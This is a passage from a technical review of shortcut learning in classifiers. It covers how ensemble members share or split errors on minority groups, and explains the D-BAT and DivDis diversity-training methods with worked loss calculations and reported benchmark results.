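| Pixel, 95% | 67% | Conflict, but weaker than with the tint |
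| Pixel, 100% | 68% | Conflict at first, then more agreement |

Accuracy was measured after 25 epochs, and guessing would give 33%. Ensembles of five showed a similar tendency with the tint. On familiar digits without the tint, members generally disagreed less, although disagreement stayed high when every training image was tinted.

With the single pixel in every training image, members agreed more as training continued. Wimmer and colleagues describe this as a sort of model collapse but don't identify a cause. The result shows that members can agree even when the shortcut is missing, but it is less certain than the result for the tint because accuracy varied widely between the three runs. The paper's plots include only the 20% of predictions with the lowest confidence, so they don't show how common conflict was across the whole test set, particularly for the weaker shortcuts.

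Networks that all rely on colour can still disagree about a colourless digit. Suppose each member scores a class by how much of its colour the image contains. On a red image, a member might give the red class a score of 20 and the others 0. A white digit contains red, green and blue equally, so all three scores would be about 20, with small differences due to the member's weights. If one member's red score is 5 points above its other two, softmax gives the red class a probability of 98.7%. Another member might give the same probability to blue. Training never penalised either prediction, because every training image had a tint.

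If the same members are given a 7 tinted red, each scores the red class far above the others, so they all confidently choose digits 1 to 3, and mutual information is close to 0. They agree because training determined how they respond to a red tint, whereas their response to a missing tint was left to chance. Wimmer and colleagues didn't test digits with swapped tints, so their results don't conflict with the evidence that members agree when the shortcut misleads them. But the results do mean that a test on birds cut out against a blank background could show plenty of disagreement in an ensemble that shows none for the gull in the forest.

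### Seeds that diverge on a misleading shortcut

Members sometimes disagree even when the shortcut is present. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, trained 100 copies of BERT, a language model, to judge whether one sentence implies another. The copies started from the same pretrained weights and differed only in the starting weights of the final classifier and the order of the training examples.

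On ordinary test examples, the copies were almost interchangeable. Their accuracy ranged from 83.6% to 84.8%, and two copies gave the same label to 93.1% of the examples on average. Two classifiers with 84% accuracy and independent errors would both be right or both be wrong on about 73% of examples, so the copies' error consistency was at least 0.74. All 100 copies were wrong on 526 of the 9,815 examples, about a third of a typical copy's errors, though some of those examples arguably had incorrect labels.

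The researchers then used a test set called HANS, designed to expose shortcuts. One shortcut is to assume that a sentence implies any other sentence made from its words. This fails when, for example, the second sentence swaps the subject and object, because "the doctor visited the lawyer" doesn't imply that the lawyer visited the doctor. On several types of sentence where this or a similar shortcut gives the wrong answer, the 100 copies had the following accuracy:

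| Type of sentence | Lowest | Highest | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepositional phrase next to the subject | 4% | 76% | 41% |
| Subject and object swapped | 0% | 66% | 19% |
| Subject of a clause mistaken for an object | 0% | 5% | 2% |
| Passive | 0% | 4% | 1% |

The copies' accuracies limit how much or how little they can disagree. The best and worst copies on swapped sentences must have given different answers to at least 66% of them. On passives, no copy was right more than 4% of the time, so any two copies could differ on at most 8% of the sentences, and any five must have all been wrong on the same 80% or more. The same 100 networks therefore diverged on swapped sentences but shared nearly all their errors on passives, although the shortcut was misleading in both.

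McCoy and colleagues suggest that training can settle into any of many equally attractive solutions, so small random differences decide which one. Later work supports this. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes a finding that the copies that generalised well and those that relied on word overlap sit in separate basins, which are low-loss regions of weights that no low-loss path connects. Pretraining may have helped make both solutions accessible. BERT had already learned a good deal about sentence structure, so using word order may have been nearly as easy as counting shared words. This would match the experiments by Shah and colleagues, in which different seeds produced useful variety only when features were about equally simple.

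Small differences in accuracy between seeds are much weaker evidence that the models learned different rules. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) trained two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each on another language task. The smaller model's test error had a standard deviation of 0.80 points between runs, but the paper estimated that this would fall to 0.21 on an unlimited test set, so most of the variation came from which test examples each run happened to get right. For the larger model, the estimated fall was only from 2.24 to 2.08, so its runs did differ in quality.

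### Do ordinary ensembles help weak groups?

If members shared all their errors, averaging them wouldn't help. Ko, D'souza and colleagues (2023), in *FAIR-Ensemble*, found that it often helps the weakest groups most. They trained 20 networks with the same architecture and settings and compared the ensemble with a single network. On two image collections, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, their groups were the ten classes that a single network classified best and the ten it classified worst. On CelebA, they looked at blond men. With a ResNet-18, accuracy changed as follows:

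| Test images | One network | Twenty networks |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, ten best classes | 92.0% | 94.2% |
| CIFAR-100, ten worst classes | 49.7% | 59.1% |
| TinyImageNet, ten best classes | 84.2% | 86.6% |
| TinyImageNet, ten worst classes | 16.6% | 24.8% |
| CelebA, all images | 92.0% | 94.0% |
| CelebA, blond men | 9.4% | 21.8% |

Average accuracy levelled off after four or five networks, but accuracy on the worst classes kept improving as more networks were added. The order of the training images caused most of the variation between networks, and the starting weights caused little.

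Ko and colleagues explain the gains with *churn*, the share of images to which two networks give different labels. On TinyImageNet, churn was 9.2% for the best classes and 33.2% for the worst. Their conclusion that errors on the worst classes don't come from a "systemic failure" goes too far, because two networks still give the same label to 66.8% of the images in those classes. Even if each network were as accurate there as the whole ensemble, at 24.8%, both would give the same wrong label to at least 42% of the images. The size of the gain is also uncertain, because the researchers picked the worst classes using the single network's results. Some of those classes probably scored low partly by bad luck, and would have improved with any new network.

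The CelebA result avoids that selection problem and is the closest to a shortcut test, since gender is the shortcut for hair colour. An ensemble of twenty networks more than doubled a single network's 9.4% accuracy on blond men, but still misclassified 78% of them. Majority voting can't explain the whole gain, because if members average 9.4%, at least half of them can be right on no more than 18.9% of the images. The rest must come from averaging probabilities, which gives confident members more influence, or from a single-network score that was lower than the members' average.

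Schweighofer, Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues (2025), in *The Disparate Benefits of Deep Ensembles*, found that ensembles sometimes help the group that already does better. They trained 1,000 networks across five architectures and tested ensembles of ten on fifteen tasks, using two face datasets and one chest X-ray dataset, with groups based on age, gender and race. The ensemble beat its average member on every task, but the gap between groups sometimes widened. When networks classified faces as young or old, for example, accuracy rose by 2.2 percentage points, but the true positive rate (the share of positive cases that the model identifies) rose only for men, which widened the gap between men and women by 1.7 points. Across all fifteen tasks, the change in the gap between groups ranged from a narrowing of 0.8 points to a widening of 1.7.

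The researchers attribute the ensemble's uneven benefit across groups to differences in how much members' predictions vary within each group. They tested this by training networks to distinguish T-shirts from shirts using pairs of pictures. In one group, each pair showed the same picture twice. In the other, each pair showed two different pictures from the same class, so members could learn to rely on different ones. Members' predictions varied more in the second group, and only that group benefited from the ensemble. When the researchers gradually replaced the second picture in these pairs with noise, both the variation and the uneven benefit shrank.

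The two sets of results are compatible, because both link a group's improvement to disagreement among members on that group. Members disagreed more on the weak classes in the experiments by Ko and colleagues, but more on the stronger group in some of the tasks studied by Schweighofer and colleagues. If every member follows the shortcut on a minority group, that group would gain nothing from ensembling.

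Disagreement alone isn't enough to improve a group's accuracy, as the earlier table of independent errors shows. *OxEnsemble* (Rystrøm, Fu and Russell, 2025) uses a condition called *competence*, which roughly means that the members together are more often confidently right than confidently wrong. To define it exactly, let *W* be the share of members that are wrong on an image. For every *t* below one half, images with *W* between *t* and one half must be at least as common as images with *W* between one half and 1 − *t*. Under this condition, a majority vote is at least as accurate as the average member. With independent errors, the condition holds if every member finds more than half of a group's positive cases and fails if every member finds fewer than half. In the paper's experiments on two medical image datasets, no group met the condition when the required minimum was below 50%. Minority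 groups with a strong shortcut often fall below that level.

Few studies from 2025 or 2026 directly compare disagreement on errors with disagreement on correct answers within groups defined by a shortcut. *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation via Evidential Alignment* (2025) reports that epistemic uncertainty correlated with group labels on all its datasets, including Waterbirds. But that uncertainty came from a separate method designed to identify a trained model's biases, not from differences between random seeds. Disagreement between models with different regularisation also doesn't show how often ordinary ensemble members disagree.

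### When to expect agreement

Members are most likely to share minority-group errors when the shortcut is visible in the test image, nearly always predicted the right label in training, and is much easier to learn than the core feature. Digit-and-photograph collages meet all three conditions. Agreement is less likely when the core feature is about as easy to learn, as it may have been for some of the BERT sentences, or when the training set has enough exceptions to the shortcut that members learn different partial solutions. Removing the shortcut from the test image can also make members disagree, but the single-pixel experiment suggests this isn't reliable.

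The BERT results also show that one kind of minority example is a poor guide to another. A low-compute first check is to train a second member with a new seed and compare the two members' errors on each minority group. If both are wrong on nearly every image that either gets wrong, more seeds will probably add little disagreement there, and the members will need a training objective that makes them disagree.

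## D-BAT: training each new member to contradict the earlier ones

Pagliardini and colleagues designed D-BAT (Diversity-By-disAgreement Training) to make the members of an ensemble learn different rules. The first member trains normally, so it usually learns the shortcut. The second member learns from the same labelled images, but its training objective also penalises it for agreeing with the first member on a separate set of images, the *disagreement data*, which don't have to be labelled.

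Suppose the first member classifies birds by the background. If the second did the same, the two would agree on every image in the disagreement data and the penalty would be high. To lower the penalty, the second member needs a rule that fits the training labels but gives different answers on the disagreement data. Classifying by the bird itself is one such rule, but only if the disagreement data include images where the bird and the background suggest different labels. Unlabelled photographs from the place where the classifier will be used may well include some.

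Some older methods also train a second network in response to the first, giving extra weight to the training images the first one misclassified. Pagliardini and colleagues point out that these methods fail under complete correlation, because the first network classifies every training image correctly and leaves no mistakes to weight.

### The argument from worst-case loss

The method comes from domain adaptation theory, which studies how a model trained on one kind of data performs on another. Call the first member *h*₁, and let F be the set of all functions that label the training data correctly. Without labels for the new data, nobody can measure *h*₁'s error there, but it is possible to bound it:

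1. Assume that some function *h** is right on both the training data and the new data.
2. The error of *h*₁ on the new data is then the share of images on which it disagrees with *h**.
3. Because *h** fits the training data, it belongs to F. So this share can't exceed the largest disagreement between *h*₁ and any function in F.

D-BAT trains the second member to approximate the function in F that disagrees most with *h*₁. Suppose F contained only two rules, "go by the bird" and "go by the background", and the background was misleading in half of the new photographs. If *h*₁ used the background, the second member would use the bird. They would disagree on half of the photographs, so *h*₁ could be wrong on up to half of them. Whichever rule was correct, one of the two members would have learned it, but we couldn't tell which one from this argument.

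The assumption in step 1 fails if the labelling changes. If pathologists at a new hospital called some borderline tissue a tumour but those at the training hospitals called it normal, no function would be right in both places. The correct labelling for the new hospital would lie outside F, so the error of *h*₁ could exceed the bound.

F is also too large for the bound to be useful. A deep network can fit almost any labelling, so F includes functions that match every training label and contradict *h*₁ on every new image, which makes the bound 100%. In practice, what the second member learns depends on which way of contradicting the first is easiest to learn.

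### The agreement term

For a task with classes 0 and 1, let *p*₁ and *p*₂ be the two members' predicted probabilities for one disagreement image. D-BAT's diversity loss for that image is

A = −ln[*p*₁(0)*p*₂(1) + *p*₁(1)*p*₂(0)]

The expression in brackets is the probability that the two members would give different labels if each drew its label independently from its own predicted probabilities. If both assign 0.9 to class 0, this probability is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18, and the loss is 1.71. If the second member assigns 0.9 to class 1 instead, the probability is 0.82 and the loss falls to 0.20.

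| First member, class 0 | Second member, class 0 | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 3.92 |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 1.71 |
| 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 0.50 | Any value | 0.69 |

The loss grows without limit as both members approach certainty about the same class. When the first member is undecided about an image, the loss is the same whatever the second predicts, so that image has no effect on training. Most of the pressure to disagree comes from images the first member is confident about, and a network that relies on a shortcut is usually confident when the shortcut is present.

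The second member minimises its ordinary training loss plus the diversity loss multiplied by a weight, α. If the first member is certain, the diversity loss becomes the ordinary log loss with the first member's prediction reversed and used as the label. This gives the second member the correct label for unlabelled minority images that the first member gets wrong, but an incorrect label for images that the first member gets right. This is why D-BAT's results depend heavily on the spurious ratio of the disagreement data.

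The logistic model with two weights shows the effect. Its training inputs are (3*y*, *y*), with the shortcut first, and each one pushes the weights in the direction (3, 1). If the disagreement data are minority inputs, (−3*y*, *y*), which the first member misclassifies with about 98% probability, the diversity loss pushes the second member's weights in the direction (−3, 1). When α is 1 and there are equally many inputs of each kind, the pushes on the shortcut weight almost cancel while those on the core weight add up, so the second member learns to rely almost entirely on the core feature. With a smaller α, the second member learns the shortcut first, much as it would if the training set had a smaller share of minority examples.

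For tasks with more than two classes, the method takes the class that one member predicts, combines all the others into a single "not this class", and applies the same formula. Pagliardini and colleagues found that using either member's predicted class worked well. The formula doesn't favour any particular alternative, so if the first member predicts that a digit is a 3, the second can lower its loss by predicting any other digit. If the first member gives its top class less than half of the probability, the formula pushes the second member towards that class. This matters little for confident shortcut errors, but it could weaken the method on a task with many classes, such as Office-Home, which has 65.

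D-BAT aims to maximise how often the two members' labels differ. A count of differing labels has no useful gradient, so D-BAT minimises the formula above instead. Marchant, Cullen and colleagues (2025), in *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates*, note that minimising this substitute has no formal guarantee of maximising disagreement, even with unlimited data. They prove that two related losses lack this property when there are more than two classes, and they propose a loss that has it. When the first member is certain, D-BAT's loss reduces to theirs, so the missing guarantee probably matters little when that member is confident.

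### Choosing α and training in sequence

The best value of α ranged from 1 to 0.000001 across the experiments. Pagliardini and colleagues give two reasons for using a small value. First, large networks can more easily find ways to disagree that have nothing to do with the features they use on the training images. Second, when the disagreement data closely resemble the training data, the first member may already be right about most of them, so a strong penalty would force the second member into errors.

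Pagliardini and colleagues found it unstable to train the members at the same time, with each penalised for agreeing with the other. On a two-dimensional example, training in sequence produced one very simple rule and one slightly more complex rule, while simultaneous training produced two rules of higher complexity and lost the simplest one. They wanted to keep the simplest rule because the user doesn't know in advance which feature is the shortcut, and the simplest feature could be the right one.

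D-BAT trains its members one after another, so they can't be trained in parallel like the members of a deep ensemble. A third member must also disagree with both earlier members, which is impossible in a two-class task on inputs where those two already disagree. On those inputs, the average of the two agreement terms is lowest when the third member assigns a probability of 0.5 to each class. For two-class tasks, most of the benefit should therefore come from the second member.

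*Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection* (Rubinstein, Scimeca and colleagues, 2024) used the D-BAT loss to train five members simultaneously on ImageNet, updating only the last two layers of each network to save computation. On slightly corrupted photographs, the five members averaged 1.04 different labels per image, compared with 1.09 for an ordinary ensemble under the same restriction. The loss had almost no effect there, but the original procedure trains whole networks one after another, so this experiment didn't test it.

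### Why the second member turns to the other feature

Pagliardini and colleagues prove that D-BAT finds a second feature in a simple setting. An image has a colour, a shape and a label, each either 0 or 1. In the training data all three are always equal, so colour and shape predict the label equally well. The first member uses only colour. If the disagreement data are spread evenly over the combinations absent from training, the second member will use only shape (Theorem 3.1).

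There are eight combinations of colour, shape and label. Neither member sees the label on the disagreement data, so two pairs of combinations share a row here:

| Colour | Shape | Label | Role | First member | Second member |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | Training | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | Training | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 or 1 | Disagreement | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 or 1 | Disagreement | 1 | 0 |
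| 0 | 0 | 1 | Omitted from the proof | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | Omitted from the proof | 1 | 1 |

The training labels determine the second member's answers when colour and shape match. When colour and shape differ, the diversity loss is lowest if the second member gives the opposite answer to the first. These two requirements cover all four possible images, and a second member that meets both always answers by shape.

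The theorem's wording and its proof treat the last two rows differently. The combinations in these rows are absent from training, so the theorem as worded includes them in the disagreement data. But they differ from training examples only in their labels, so a member can't tell their images from training images. On these images, the second member would have to agree with the first to fit the training labels and contradict it to lower the diversity loss. The proof avoids this conflict by averaging over only the two images in which colour and shape differ. Benoit and colleagues show that the conflict arises when the disagreement data include images like those in the training set.

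The theorem also depends on the images having only two features, so that classifying by shape is the only rule left that satisfies both requirements. A photograph contains many other features, and the second member could use any of them to contradict the first.

### Accuracy with and without D-BAT

Pagliardini and colleagues tested pairs of members on six datasets, first with disagreement data from the same distribution as the test images. In Colored-MNIST, each of the ten digits has its own colour during training and a random colour at test time. The MNIST-Fashion collages pair a 0 or 1 with a picture of a coat or a dress, and the clothing determines the label at test time.

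| Dataset | Ordinary training | D-BAT | D-BAT, different disagreement data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colored-MNIST | 12.3% | 90.2% | 90.1% (five digits only) |
| MNIST-Fashion | 52.9% | 94.8% | 89.0% |
| MNIST-CIFAR | 50.0% | 73.3% | 58.0% |
| Camelyon17 | 80.3% | 93.1% | 88.8% |
| Waterbirds | 86.0% | 88.7% | Not tested |
| Office-Home | 50.4% | 51.1% | 51.7% |

The scores are for the member with the higher validation accuracy. On the first three datasets, the validation images had random shortcuts, like the test images. The Waterbirds validation images had balanced backgrounds, the Office-Home ones came from the same set of real-world photographs as the test images, and the Camelyon17 ones came from a hospital outside the training set. The researchers didn't use the test labels to choose a member, so this isn't oracle selection. But it requires labelled images from outside the training distribution,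 which someone with only completely correlated data doesn't have. The researchers also used such images to tune α on the natural datasets.

All the scores are average accuracies, not worst-group accuracies. The difference matters most for the MNIST-CIFAR collages, where the digit is random and therefore misleading in about half of the test images (the minority group). A member could average 73.3% by getting all the other images right and only 46.6% of the minority images, so the average doesn't show that the member did better than chance on that group. By the same calculation, accuracy on the minority images in MNIST-Fashion is at least 89.6%. In Colored-MNIST the random colour is misleading about nine times in ten, so minority accuracy must be at least 89%. The evidence that D-BAT recovered the core feature is therefore strong for the clothing and the digit shapes, but weaker for the CIFAR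 photographs.

Pagliardini and colleagues used the standard Waterbirds training set, so ordinary training included some minority images. Their baseline accuracy of 86.0% is lower than the 97.3% average reported by Sagawa and colleagues, who weighted their average so that minority images had little influence on it. D-BAT's gain of 2.7 points could have come from any of the four groups. Benoit and colleagues did measure worst-group accuracy on the harder Waterbirds-CC. D-BAT reached 57.1% with one of their better pretrained networks, whether the ensemble had two members or five.

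D-BAT's largest improvement on natural images was 12.8 points, on Camelyon17, but it is hard to explain. The best α was 0.000001, the smallest value tested. At that α, if both members assign 99% probability to the same class on a disagreement image, the diversity loss changes the second member's output about 20,000 times less than the classification loss does on a training image that member already classifies correctly with 99% probability. The diversity loss could therefore have much effect only late in training, when the network had fitted the labelled images almost perfectly. The improvement may still be due to the diversity loss, but it is weaker evidence for the intended mechanism than the results on coloured digits.

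On Office-Home, the 0.7-point difference is within the variation between runs. That dataset has no deliberately added shortcut, so the first member may not have been relying on one feature that the second could replace.

Averaging the two D-BAT members' predictions also gave higher accuracy than an ordinary ensemble of two, with increases from 80.9% to 91.9% on Camelyon17, from 85.8% to 87.5% on Waterbirds and from 52.0% to 52.7% on Office-Home. On Camelyon17 and Waterbirds, the D-BAT average was slightly less accurate than the selected member alone. Pagliardini and colleagues don't report averages for the three datasets with complete correlation. If one member followed the shortcut and the other followed the core feature with equal confidence, their average on a minority image would be close to a tie.

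### When the disagreement data differ from the test data

Because users may not have unlabelled images from the setting where they will use the classifier, Pagliardini and colleagues repeated five of the experiments with other disagreement data. For the collages, they paired the 0s and 1s with categories that were in neither the training nor the test set, such as frogs and cats in place of cars and trucks. For Camelyon17, they used unlabelled tissue from a hospital other than the test hospital.

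On MNIST-CIFAR, accuracy fell from 73.3% to 58.0%, erasing most of D-BAT's benefit. A frog is neither a car nor a truck, so the second member can contradict the first on frogs without learning how cars differ from trucks. Accuracy fell much less on the clothing collages, perhaps because other clothes share more of the features that distinguish a coat from a dress. On Camelyon17, it fell from 93.1% to 88.8%, still 8.5 points above ordinary training.

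D-BAT's score on the coloured digits hardly changed, but the task was easier. The training and test sets contained only the digits 0 to 4, while the disagreement data were the digits 5 to 9 in random colours. Ordinary training scored 27.1% on this version, up from 12.3%. On Office-Home, with the Art images as disagreement data, D-BAT and ordinary training both scored 51.7%.

### Tests of uncertainty

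Pagliardini and colleagues also tested whether D-BAT ensembles are less confident on images unlike the training data. In their first experiment, pairs of networks learned to distinguish 0s from 1s, with the digits 2 to 9 as disagreement data. The test images were mixtures of a 0 and a 1, computed pixel by pixel as

*t* × (image of a 1) + (1 − *t*) × (image of a 0)

with *t* running from −1 to 2. At *t* = 0 the image is an ordinary 0, and at *t* = 1 it is an ordinary 1. Values between these give a blend, and values outside them exaggerate the difference between the digits until the image resembles neither. Ideally, uncertainty would be low near 0 and 1 and high everywhere else.

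The ordinary ensembles were uncertain only about blends near the boundary between the classes. The entropy of their averaged prediction was almost zero when *t* was below 0 or above 1. D-BAT ensembles were also uncertain about these exaggerated images, while accuracy on real digits stayed at about 99%. The D-BAT ensembles' entropy varied considerably between runs because training encouraged disagreement on other digits, not on these mixtures.

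In the second experiment, ensembles of four models learned to classify five of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, with the other five as disagreement data. They then classified photographs from CIFAR-100, a collection with different categories. Deep ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout often gave their predicted class a probability above 0.9, while most of D-BAT's probabilities were below 0.7. D-BAT's accuracy on the five learned classes was 91.2%, slightly below the 92% for deep ensembles.

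These experiments show that training members to disagree on some unfamiliar images can make them disagree on others. They don't test whether members disagree on minority-group errors, such as the gull in the forest. Such a test would also have to include majority images, because a second member that contradicted the first everywhere outside the training set would contradict its correct answers as often as its errors.

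*Breaking Diversity Collapse in Spiking Pseudo-Ensembles for Efficient OOD Detection* (2026) trained classifiers on satellite images and measured how well they recognised images from two other aerial datasets as unfamiliar. The classifiers were spiking networks, whose units communicate in discrete pulses, and the researchers trained several output heads on each frozen network. They compared heads trained with and without a loss that encourages disagreement on blurred images, keeping everything else the same, so the comparison isolates the effect of the loss well. The loss raised AUROC only slightly, by 1.3 to 2.0 points with one architecture and by 0.5 to 0.8 with another.

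### Telling the datasets apart as a new shortcut

Pagliardini and colleagues state one main limitation. The second member may learn to tell the training images from the disagreement data instead of learning a new feature, if that is easier.

In the colour-and-shape example, we could add a third feature, a small mark that appears on every disagreement image and no training image. The second member can then predict by colour when there is no mark and reverse that prediction when there is one. This rule fits every training label and contradicts the first member on every disagreement image, so it satisfies both parts of the objective as well as the shape rule does, without using shape. On test images, it agrees with the first member unless the mark is present, in which case it gives the opposite answer even when the first member is right.

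In real data, the mark could be a different camera or a hospital's staining method. In the altered MNIST-CIFAR experiment, it is the absence of a car or truck. The reversed-colour rule achieves both low training loss and high disagreement, so neither measure can reveal the problem. Detecting it requires labelled images in which the original shortcut is misleading, and majority images from the same source as the disagreement data. A member that has learned the core feature will do well on both sets, but one that reverses the first member's answers will fail on the majority images.

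## DivDis: training several heads to predict independently

D-BAT rewards a member for contradicting an earlier one, which it can do by reversing the shortcut, without learning anything new. In *Diversify and Disambiguate*, Lee and colleagues propose DivDis, which rewards independence instead. Two members are independent if knowing one's answers doesn't help predict the other's. A reversed copy is no more independent than an exact copy, because each of its answers follows from the original's.

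The method has two stages. First, the members learn different rules. Then the user picks one member using a few labelled images (16 in most of the experiments) from the setting where the classifier will be used.

### One network with several heads

The members of a DivDis ensemble share a single *feature extractor*, which turns each image into a list of numbers. Each member is a *head*, a final layer with its own weights that turns those numbers into class probabilities. Most of the experiments use two heads.

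Each training step uses a batch of labelled training images and a batch of disagreement data. One loss trains every head to fit the labels, and a second trains each pair of heads to predict independently on the disagreement data. Both losses also update the shared extractor. All the heads train at once, so none is an ordinary classifier trained beforehand, as D-BAT's first member is.

A DivDis training step takes about twice as much time and memory as usual, mainly because the network has to process two batches. Extra heads add little, whereas D-BAT trains a whole new network for each member.

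### The three-part objective

DivDis minimises

Σᵢ L(*i*) + λ₁ Σᵢ≠ⱼ M(*i*, *j*) + λ₂ Σᵢ R(*i*)

L(*i*) is head *i*'s cross-entropy on the labelled images. M(*i*, *j*) is the mutual information between the predictions of heads *i* and *j* on the disagreement data, and R(*i*) is a regulariser. The user chooses the weights λ₁ and λ₂.

To calculate M, take each image in the batch and multiply the probability that head *i* gives to class *a* by the probability that head *j* gives to class *b*. The average of these products over the batch is J(*a*, *b*). Let *q*ᵢ(*a*) be the average probability that head *i* gives to class *a*. Then

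M(*i*, *j*) = Σ J(*a*, *b*) ln [J(*a*, *b*) / (*q*ᵢ(*a*) *q*ⱼ(*b*))]

where the sum runs over every pair of classes. If the heads are independent, J(*a*, *b*) equals *q*ᵢ(*a*) *q*ⱼ(*b*), so every logarithm is 0 and so is M.

M measures mutual information between two heads' predictions across many images, and it is high when one head's answers can be inferred from the other's. This differs from the mutual information used to measure disagreement, which compares several members' predictions for one image and is high when they differ.

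Suppose two heads are always certain, and each predicts "landbird" for half of the images and "waterbird" for the other half. If they always agree, J is 0.5 for each of the two matching pairs of labels and 0 for the mixed pairs. The product of the averages is 0.25 for every pair, so

M = 0.5 ln(0.5/0.25) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.25) = ln 2 ≈ 0.69 nats

If the heads always give opposite answers, J is 0.5 for each of the two mixed pairs, and M is again 0.69. If the heads agree on half of the images, J is 0.25 for all four pairs, and M is 0. M is 0.13 when they agree on 75% or 25% of the images, and 0.37 when they agree on 90% or 10%.

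A head can also become independent by giving every image the same answer. If one head predicts "landbird" for all the disagreement data, its answers reveal nothing about the other head's, so M is 0. Such a head can still fit the training labels if it can tell the two sets of images apart, which is the same loophole that D-BAT has. The regulariser penalises this solution:

R(*i*) = Σₐ *q*ᵢ(*a*) ln [*q*ᵢ(*a*) / *p*(*a*)]

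Here *p*(*a*) is the share of images that the user expects to belong to class *a*. With two equally common classes, R is 0.69 for a head that always predicts "landbird" and 0 for one that predicts each class half the time. Lee and colleagues suggest using the training set's class shares if the disagreement data are likely to have a similar mix. The results don't seem very sensitive to this choice, since worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was still close to 80% with an assumed share of only 0.1.

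Neither M nor R prevents a head from making uncertain predictions. If two heads prefer the same class on every image, M is 0.69 when they give that class a probability of 1, but only 0.22 when they give it 0.9. A head that gives both classes 0.5 on every image brings M down to 0, and R doesn't penalise it because its average prediction is also evenly split. Only training on the labelled images forces a head to make confident predictions. When the first member is confident, D-BAT's loss penalises uncertain predictions more than M and R do.

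### Independence and opposition

Suppose the disagreement data contain equal numbers of landbirds on land, landbirds on water, waterbirds on land and waterbirds on water. The first head goes by the background. The second head has several options:

| Second head's rule | Agreement with the first | M | R | Fits the training labels? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go by the background | 100% | 0.69 | 0 | Yes |
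| Reverse the background | 0% | 0.69 | 0 | No |
| Always "landbird" | 50% | 0 | 0.69 | No |
| Right on majority images, 0.5 on minority images | 75% | 0.13 | 0 | Yes |
| Go by the bird | 50% | 0 | 0 | Yes |

Classifying by the bird is the only rule here that satisfies all three parts of the objective. The training labels force the heads to agree on majority images, which make up half of the disagreement data, so they must disagree on every minority image to agree on only half of the images overall.

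A loss that rewards opposition would rank the second row first, but the reversed rule adds no useful variety. Lee and colleagues point out that a classifier and its exact opposite disagree completely while relying on the same input features. Neither member of such an ensemble would have learned anything about birds, even though the two would disagree about every photograph.

Benoit and colleagues prove this contrast for linear classifiers in two dimensions, assuming fully confident members trained one after the other. When the shortcut is right on half of the disagreement data, training for opposition produces the reversed shortcut, while training for independence produces the true rule. Opposition does better when the shortcut is always wrong on that data, so neither loss is best for all disagreement data.

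The argument from the table fails, as D-BAT's does, if the second head can distinguish the disagreement data from the training images. Any evenly split labelling unrelated to the background, even a random one, would then bring both M and R to 0.

### Toy tasks in two and three dimensions

Lee and colleagues first tried DivDis on points in a square. The labelled points filled only the upper-left quarter (class 0) and the lower-right quarter (class 1), so the horizontal and vertical coordinates predicted the label equally well. The disagreement data covered all four quarters, and the true label depended only on the horizontal coordinate.

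An ordinary classifier tends towards a diagonal boundary that uses both coordinates. A boundary exactly on the diagonal would correctly classify 75% of the points in the whole square. The two DivDis heads also started with similar boundaries. For roughly the first 100 steps, cross-entropy fell while the mutual information between the heads rose. After that both fell, and the heads separated until one used the horizontal coordinate and the other the vertical one.

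With 20 linear heads, the boundaries spread over the whole range of straight lines that fit the labelled points, including the diagonal. Pagliardini and colleagues had found that simultaneous training failed to find the simplest rule on their own two-dimensional example, but that didn't happen here. In a further test, noise in the horizontal coordinate kept the true rule from fitting the labelled points perfectly, but one of two heads still found it.

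Lee and colleagues compared DivDis with independent training on data with three coordinates, each of which predicted the label. They measured how strongly each model's predictions correlated with each coordinate. Independently trained models all used a roughly equal mix of the three. Each DivDis head came much closer to using a single coordinate, whether there were two, three or five heads.

This shows clearly that different seeds can lead to the same rule, but it doesn't test simplicity bias, because no coordinate was simpler than the others. In an experiment by Shah and colleagues, different seeds settled on different features of equal complexity. Their features alternated in bands, whereas the coordinates here were linear, so a model could probably add them together, and gradient descent would then reach much the same sum from every starting point.

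### Accuracy under complete correlation

On Waterbirds-CC, Lee and colleagues compared several ways of training two members. The worst-group accuracies were:

| Method | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary ensemble | 34.8% |
| Better member of an ordinary ensemble | 36.0% |
| Earlier diversity method by Damien Teney and colleagues | 33.4% |
| DivDis | 82.4% |

Choosing the better member of the ordinary ensemble helped by only 1.2 points, so most of DivDis's advantage must come from the first stage. But DivDis also trained on unlabelled images that the ordinary ensemble never used. In these images, taken from the Waterbirds validation set, the background matches the bird half the time, the ideal mix for a loss that rewards independence. Benoit and colleagues got much weaker results on Waterbirds-CC with some other pretrained networks.

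The baselines are a little hard to reconcile. Lee and colleagues report only 7.0% for a single ordinary network. With two classes, the average of two predictions can be right only if at least one of them is right, so two networks that each got 7% of the same group right could reach at most 14% together. The ensemble's 34.8% probably comes from a different training setup. The best baseline, the worst-group training of Sagawa and colleagues, reached 47.1%, still 35 points below DivDis.

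DivDis also had higher worst-group accuracy than ordinary training on four of the five other completely correlated tasks. In MultiNLI-CC, the model classifies whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The shortcut is a negation word such as "never", which is common in contradictions.

| Task (shortcut) | One ordinary network | DivDis without R | DivDis |
|---|---|---|---|
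| Waterbirds-CC | 7.0% | 77.5% | 82.4% |
| CelebA-CC, mouth slightly open (lipstick) | 57.0% | 85.9% | 85.6% |
| CelebA-CC, attractive (smiling) | 41.1% | 69.3% | 68.5% |
| CelebA-CC, wavy hair (high cheekbones) | 71.9% | 62.0% | 67.1% |
| CelebA-CC, heavy make-up (big lips) | 23.0% | 67.4% | 73.5% |
| MultiNLI-CC (negation) | 22.8% | 67.6% | 71.5% |

Wavy hair is the exception, with DivDis scoring almost 5 points below ordinary training, while worst-group training reached 83.7%. The ordinary network was already fairly accurate, so it had probably learned a good deal about hair, and making the heads predict independently may have done more harm than good. The regulariser helped on four tasks and made almost no difference on the other two, so the heads don't usually collapse without it.

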